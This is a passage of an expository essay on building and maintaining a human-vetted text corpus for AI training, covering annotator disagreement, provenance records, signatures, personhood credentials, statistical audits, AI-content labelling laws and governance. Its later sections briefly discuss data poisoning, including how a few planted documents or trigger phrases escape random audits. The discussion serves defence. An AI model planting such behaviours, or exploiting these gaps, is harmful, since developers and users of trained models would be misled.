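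Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked more than 600 people to rate posts for toxicity and also asked about their beliefs. Those who agreed more with racist statements were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A majority label therefore depends on whom the project recruited. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system that predicts how individual annotators would respond and lets its user choose the make-up of the jury. The juries that content moderators chose changed 14% of the decisions.

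Annotators disagree about inference as well as offensive language. For each of about 500 sentence pairs, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings of how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. For roughly a fifth of the pairs, the answers formed separate clusters instead of scattering around one value, and collecting more ratings did not make the clusters merge. Averaging such answers can produce a label that hardly anyone would have chosen.

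Some dissent is just carelessness, which a project can check for by asking the same people again. A careless annotator will often give a different answer, while one with a reason will usually repeat it. Consistency doesn't prove the minority is right, since its members may share a mistake. If the question has a factual answer, somebody still has to look it up. If it concerns what a phrase means to different people, the project can record who gave which answer and let later users decide.

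### When strict gates protect the people outside

Leaving text unfiltered can also harm people. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models on differently filtered text and found that quality filters improved performance on most tasks, even though they reduced the amount of training text. Filtering out toxic text made the models worse at recognising abuse, which matters to anyone who needs a model for moderation. But it also made them less likely to produce abuse, which largely benefits the groups that abuse targets.

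Bad material can do the most damage to languages with few writers, because there is little good text to outweigh it. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) had people who knew the languages, or could at least examine the text closely, audit samples from 205 language-specific collections. At least 15 contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Most of the worst were for languages with little text online. A developer who admitted all of this text to include those languages would teach a model a false version of them.

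On the Scots Wikipedia, an American teenager who did not speak Scots spent years writing thousands of articles in what was mostly English with altered spelling. Almost anyone could edit, and too few Scots speakers were checking. A reader exposed the problem in 2020. A strict rule that favoured established editors would have favoured the teenager, who was one of the site's administrators. The articles needed checking by Scots speakers, most of whom had never edited Wikipedia.

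## How could a human-vetted corpus be built and kept up?

The false Scots articles lasted for years because nobody who spoke the language had the job of rereading them. Even a corpus that starts out sound needs upkeep, because facts change and the people who remember how it was built leave. Its keepers need human-written text, a record of where it came from, some way to tell contributors apart, and a routine for finding and correcting mistakes. Other projects have tried most of these measures, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

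### Text from before the chatbots

The simplest source of human text is text written before machines could have produced it. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare it to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Makers of some sensitive instruments still seek out that steel because it is less radioactive. The paper puts the dividing line for text at 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. Much of this older text is easy to get. For example, the non-profit Common Crawl has copies of web pages from as early as 2008.

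The date on a page is weak evidence of its age, because anyone can change it. At a workshop described in the Royal Society's *Generative AI, content provenance and a public service internet*, the physicist Charles Bennett contrasted two better ways of proving a date. A kidnapper photographs a hostage with today's newspaper to show that the picture is no older than the paper. Publishing an invention shows that it is no newer than the publication.

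An archive of human text needs a way to prove when its text existed. Its keeper can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and publish it. If the text still produces the same code ten years later, it must have existed on the day the code was published. But a hash published in 2026 shows only that the text has not changed since 2026, so users must trust the keeper about the years before.

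The bigger weakness is that an archive gets old. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published its current methadone conversion on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before ChatGPT's release. An archive that stopped at the end of that month would contain years of text using the old conversion and almost none using the new one. Old text can also be wrong, and most of the broken medical questions and false Scots articles were older than ChatGPT. Keeping old text helps stop errors from building up from one model to the next, but a corpus also needs new material, and its keepers have to establish where that material came from.

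### What a record of origin can tell a user

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of companies, drew up a standard for recording where datasets come from, and the standards body OASIS is now developing it. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the standard's eight areas: the data's source, lineage (what has happened to it since), legal rights, privacy, recency, type, intended use, and restrictions.

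For MedCalc-Bench, the source would be published case reports, and the lineage would show that GPT-4 extracted the values. A careful user would know from this where to look for mistakes. But none of the eight areas covers accuracy, so a dataset with a complete record could still have errors in a quarter of its answers.

Many datasets lack even this much. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, found only a patchwork of partial tools. Records often disappear when someone combines hundreds of datasets into one. Companies also have a reason not to say what they trained on, because it may invite a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments could offer some legal protection to those who disclose their sources.

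Archivists use "provenance" in a broader sense. Since the 19th century they have kept one creator's records together, in the order the creator left them, because each document helps to explain the others. By that rule, the question about the 87-year-old man would stay linked to his hospital file, where a checker could see how his creatinine changed from day to day. Dataset makers usually cut items out of their context and shuffle them.

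More recently, archivists have also asked who else shaped a record. Tom Nesmith gives the example of a fur trader's journal written on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Crediting only the trader would leave out the Aboriginal communities who already wrote on birchbark, the family who kept the journal, and the editors who published it in 1999. A similar history of a dataset would include the annotators, their instructions, and whoever chose the filters.

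Such a record is itself testimony, since "written by a kidney specialist" shows only that someone entered those words, perhaps the contributor or a recruiter who never checked. The record adds a link to Hardwig's chain of trust but cannot replace the person at the end of it. It is still useful if it names whoever made the statement, because an auditor can then question that person or check the statement against payment records.

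### Signing the files

Digital signatures make records harder to alter unnoticed. The best-known system comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which grew out of separate projects led by Adobe and by a group of news organisations and Microsoft. A camera or editing program writes a list of statements about a file, such as when it was made and what edits followed. It ties the list to the file with a hash and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, and the check fails if either the file or the list has changed.

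A digital signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. For example, a camera will correctly sign a photograph of a fake photograph. People at the Royal Society workshop worried that the public would take a label of origin as a sign that the content is true, and would distrust genuine material from older devices that cannot produce such a label. A corpus that accepted only signed files would also exclude the owners of those devices.

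Signatures are less useful for text, because a paragraph copied out of a signed document loses its signature. But a corpus's keepers can sign each complete release, so that users can tell whether anyone has swapped items since. The signature doesn't protect users from harmful items that were already in the release when the keepers signed it.

### One credential per person

In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" to show that an online account belongs to a real person. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder could prove to a website that they had a valid credential without revealing who they were, and two websites could not use it to link the same person's accounts. This relies on zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to prove a statement is true without revealing anything else.

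The closest large-scale example is World, a project that scans people's irises to confirm that each is a different person. In September 2026 it released free software for producing zero-knowledge proofs on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). A month later it announced banking tools that also verify AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

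Credentials would help with the problem Douceur described, in which one person poses as many. If a corpus accepted at most 200 items from each credential, an attacker who wanted to add 20,000 would need 100 credentials. Some people would sell or lend theirs, but collecting 100 that way takes more effort than inventing 100 names.

The websites learn very little about a credential's holder, but the issuer has to examine the person's body or identity papers. People cannot replace their irises if a scan leaks, and those who have no papers or fear their government may not apply. A credential also doesn't show who wrote an answer. The 21 Prolific workers who made most of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions might all have qualified for one.

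### Checking 300 items at random

Since none of these records establishes that an item is right, somebody has to keep checking the items themselves. Suppose an auditor draws 300 at random and finds no faults. If a share p of the whole corpus were faulty, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

An auditor who finds no faults in the sample can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

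The result is almost the same whether the corpus has a hundred thousand items or a hundred million, so a random audit can check a very large corpus with relatively little work. At the 29 minutes per question that clinicians needed in *FindTheFlaws*, 300 items would take 145 hours, or about a month of one person's work. But the 1% limit applies only to the corpus as a whole. A language that makes up 1% of the corpus would contribute about three items to the sample, so applying the same limit to that language would require a separate audit of 300 of its items.

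A clean sample is only weak evidence that nobody has poisoned the corpus, since spot checks rarely include any of a few planted documents. If 250 of ten million documents were planted, an auditor would have to read about 120,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it. Limits on what each contributor can add and records of where documents came from are more likely to help, because an investigator can use them to trace the rest from one suspicious item.

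Faults that checkers cannot see are harder still. If auditors notice a share s of the faults in front of them, a clean sample of 300 gives

fault rate < 1% ÷ s.

The limit is 2% if they notice half and 10% if they notice a tenth. If they all learned the old methadone rule, they will approve every answer that uses it, so the audit sets no limit on that fault.

Auditors can estimate s by secretly mixing in items with known faults. If they catch 40 out of 50, s is about 80% and the limit rises to about 1.2%. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that are already known.

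Another method is to have two teams check the same sample separately. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. As with Condorcet's jury, this works only if the teams miss things independently.

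### Corrections, appeals and labels

Wikipedia probably has the best working system for corrections. Every article has a public edit history, a discussion page and a way to undo changes. The system's main weakness is that it depends on volunteers' time.

Corrections to a dataset also don't reach the copies people have already made. LAION-5B, a huge collection for training image generators, was among the most widely used of its kind until its makers withdrew it over reports of child abuse images. Developers had already trained models on it, and Longpre and colleagues report that methods for removing data from a trained model are unreliable. The maintainers of a corpus can at least number its versions, list what changed in each, and notify everyone who downloaded an earlier one.

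Contributors whose work is rejected also need a way to appeal. If a filter wrongly rejects 1% of 100,000 sound items, it makes 1,000 mistakes. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours if everyone appealed, but many contributors won't bother or won't know how. The keepers should therefore also audit a random sample of rejections. This requires storing rejected items, as the Royal Society stored Waterston's paper, although the keepers cannot store illegal material.

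A label should describe what the checkers did and did not do, as the Royal Society's notice of 1752 did. The label on the item about the 87-year-old man might read: "A program repeated the arithmetic. One physician compared the age and weight with the case report. Nobody compared the creatinine value with the hospital record." Many users will ignore such a label, so it would be more useful if software could also read it. A developer could then select only the items that a second person had answered without seeing the recorded answer.

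### What the labelling laws add

New laws on marking machine-made content could make it easier to keep such content out. As of early December 2026, the main rules are these:

| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Since August 2026, amended on 30 September | Since 1 September 2025 |
| Covers text | Yes | No, only images, video and audio | Yes |
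| Required mark | One that software can detect | Hidden data naming the provider and system, with the date and an identifier | Hidden data in the file, and usually a visible label |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary guide to meeting the EU's requirements. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the part on marking, according to Search Engine Journal. Companies that break the underlying law can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

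The marks will miss a lot of the text that matters most for training and testing, because many annotators' answers are shorter than the code's length threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the drafters set this threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of very short texts.

Some watermarked text will be worth keeping. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that using Claude just to clean up or translate a press release could mark it as AI text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published two days later, explained that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so translations carry the mark. Deleting all watermarked text from a corpus would remove a physician's own observations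 if she had written them in Tamil and used Claude to translate them into English.

Anthropic's key also doesn't help detect text from other companies' models, so the people building a corpus would have to test each document with every provider's tool, and a document that passed every test could still be machine-made.

California's law is of little use for a text corpus because it covers images, video and audio. It took effect alongside the EU's law (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*), and legislators rewrote parts of it within weeks. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now applies to almost any publicly available generator of these media, however few people use it. The hidden marks it requires must be extremely difficult to remove.

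The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require platforms to classify content as machine-made if its metadata identify it as such, possibly machine-made if only the user declares it, and suspected machine-made if the platform only detects signs of it. A corpus could record the same distinctions and let each developer decide what to leave out. The rules have a loophole, because users can ask for content without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The hidden label stays in the file, but copied text doesn't carry it.

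There is some evidence of enforcement in China. Since 14 June 2026, short-video platforms have refused to distribute AI videos that lack the required label, according to a commentary on China.com.cn, a state news site. The regulator's published cases from September include one about labelling (HexCode, 2026, *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*). This evidence does not show how much machine-made text is still unlabelled.

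### A legal right to human text?

Burden and colleagues worry more about who will own the remaining clean data. Companies that ran email, messaging or document services before 2022 have huge private stores of human writing that a new company cannot recreate. Established chatbot makers also receive ratings from millions of users, which help them improve their models and attract more users.

Existing law offers newcomers little help. Under EU competition law, they would have to prove that the company holding the data dominates its market and that its refusal to share is abusive and has no good justification. Such cases take years, and the company can cite copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Germany passed a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues see no sign yet that it works.

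They therefore propose requiring large holders to share clean data, for a reasonable payment, with anyone who can show a need for it. A "data trustee" would store the surviving data from before 2022 and add newer text that it could verify. Commercial users would pay fees into a global fund, which would cover the running costs and might pay royalties to the main contributors. Researchers might pay nothing. They base the proposal partly on the international agreements under which countries share seeds and other genetic resources.

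Burden and colleagues raise serious objections themselves. One enormous store would threaten people's privacy, and a hacker could steal from it or poison it. Its keepers would also have to stay trustworthy and independent for decades.

The case for compulsion also depends on which data are scarce. Newcomers can already download old web pages, so they mainly lack private messages, which would do the most harm to privacy if shared. People wrote these to friends and colleagues long before anyone could have asked their permission for a stranger to train a model on them. Burden and colleagues suggest letting outsiders train on sensitive data without receiving a copy, but models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. Model collapse is also a weaker argument for compulsion than it first appeared, given the experiments in which developers kept their old data. A trustee for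 public text and knowingly donated material seems easier to defend.

### Who would pay, and who would decide?

Suppose a medical corpus has 100,000 items, and a physician answers each one without seeing the recorded answer. At 29 minutes an item and $100 an hour, this costs about $4.8 million. Rechecking a tenth of the items every year adds about $480,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most libraries and volunteer groups could not.

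Companies also have the most direct use for good data. But a company that pays for a corpus will be tempted to keep it from competitors, and one that pays for a test has an interest in how its own models score. Libraries are used to maintaining collections for centuries and have less to gain from any particular answer, but few employ subject experts such as kidney specialists.

Governments can fund a corpus through taxes and require companies to contribute, but they can also press its keepers to remove material. In China, the regulator that enforces AI labelling also runs campaigns against other content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that one such campaign removed 5.6 million items that the regulator considered unlawful or against the rules. Contributor communities often know the material best, as Scots speakers would have, but they have limited time and can be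 as closed to outsiders as the early Royal Society.

It may therefore be best to divide the work. Companies could pay into a common fund, a library could hold the files, and contributors could elect the people who hear appeals. Outside auditors would draw the random samples and publish what they found. Bad audit results might drive away paying users, so the fund's managers would have some reason to want good ones. To protect the audits from that pressure, the auditors' fees should not depend on the results or on how many people use the corpus.

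### One corpus or several?

A single central corpus would be cheaper to run and easier to use than several. But everyone who used it would inherit the same mistakes, and one successful attack or one bad decision about whom to exclude would affect every model trained on it. Burden and colleagues suggest that public authorities might do better to support competing datasets.

Maintainers of independent corpora can also check them against each other. Suppose two corpora contain answers to the same 2,000 questions, and each is wrong on 5%, or 100 questions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about five questions, and they will disagree on about 190. Settling those disagreements would expose about 95 of the 100 errors in each corpus, without anyone rechecking the other 1,810 questions. The corpora need to share only a small fraction of their questions for the maintainers to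 learn how much they can rely on each other's work.

Giving the corpora separate owners is not enough to make their mistakes independent, and the same is true of panels of language models. The corpora would also need different sources and checkers, but they could share a record format so that users could compare them.

Combining several corpora can increase the risk of poisoning. If each of three corpora has a 10% chance of containing a planted behaviour, a developer who trains on all three has a 27% chance of including at least one. Comparing the corpora could expose a wrong answer that appears in only one of them, but it would not help detect a trigger phrase, because most legitimate documents also appear in only one.
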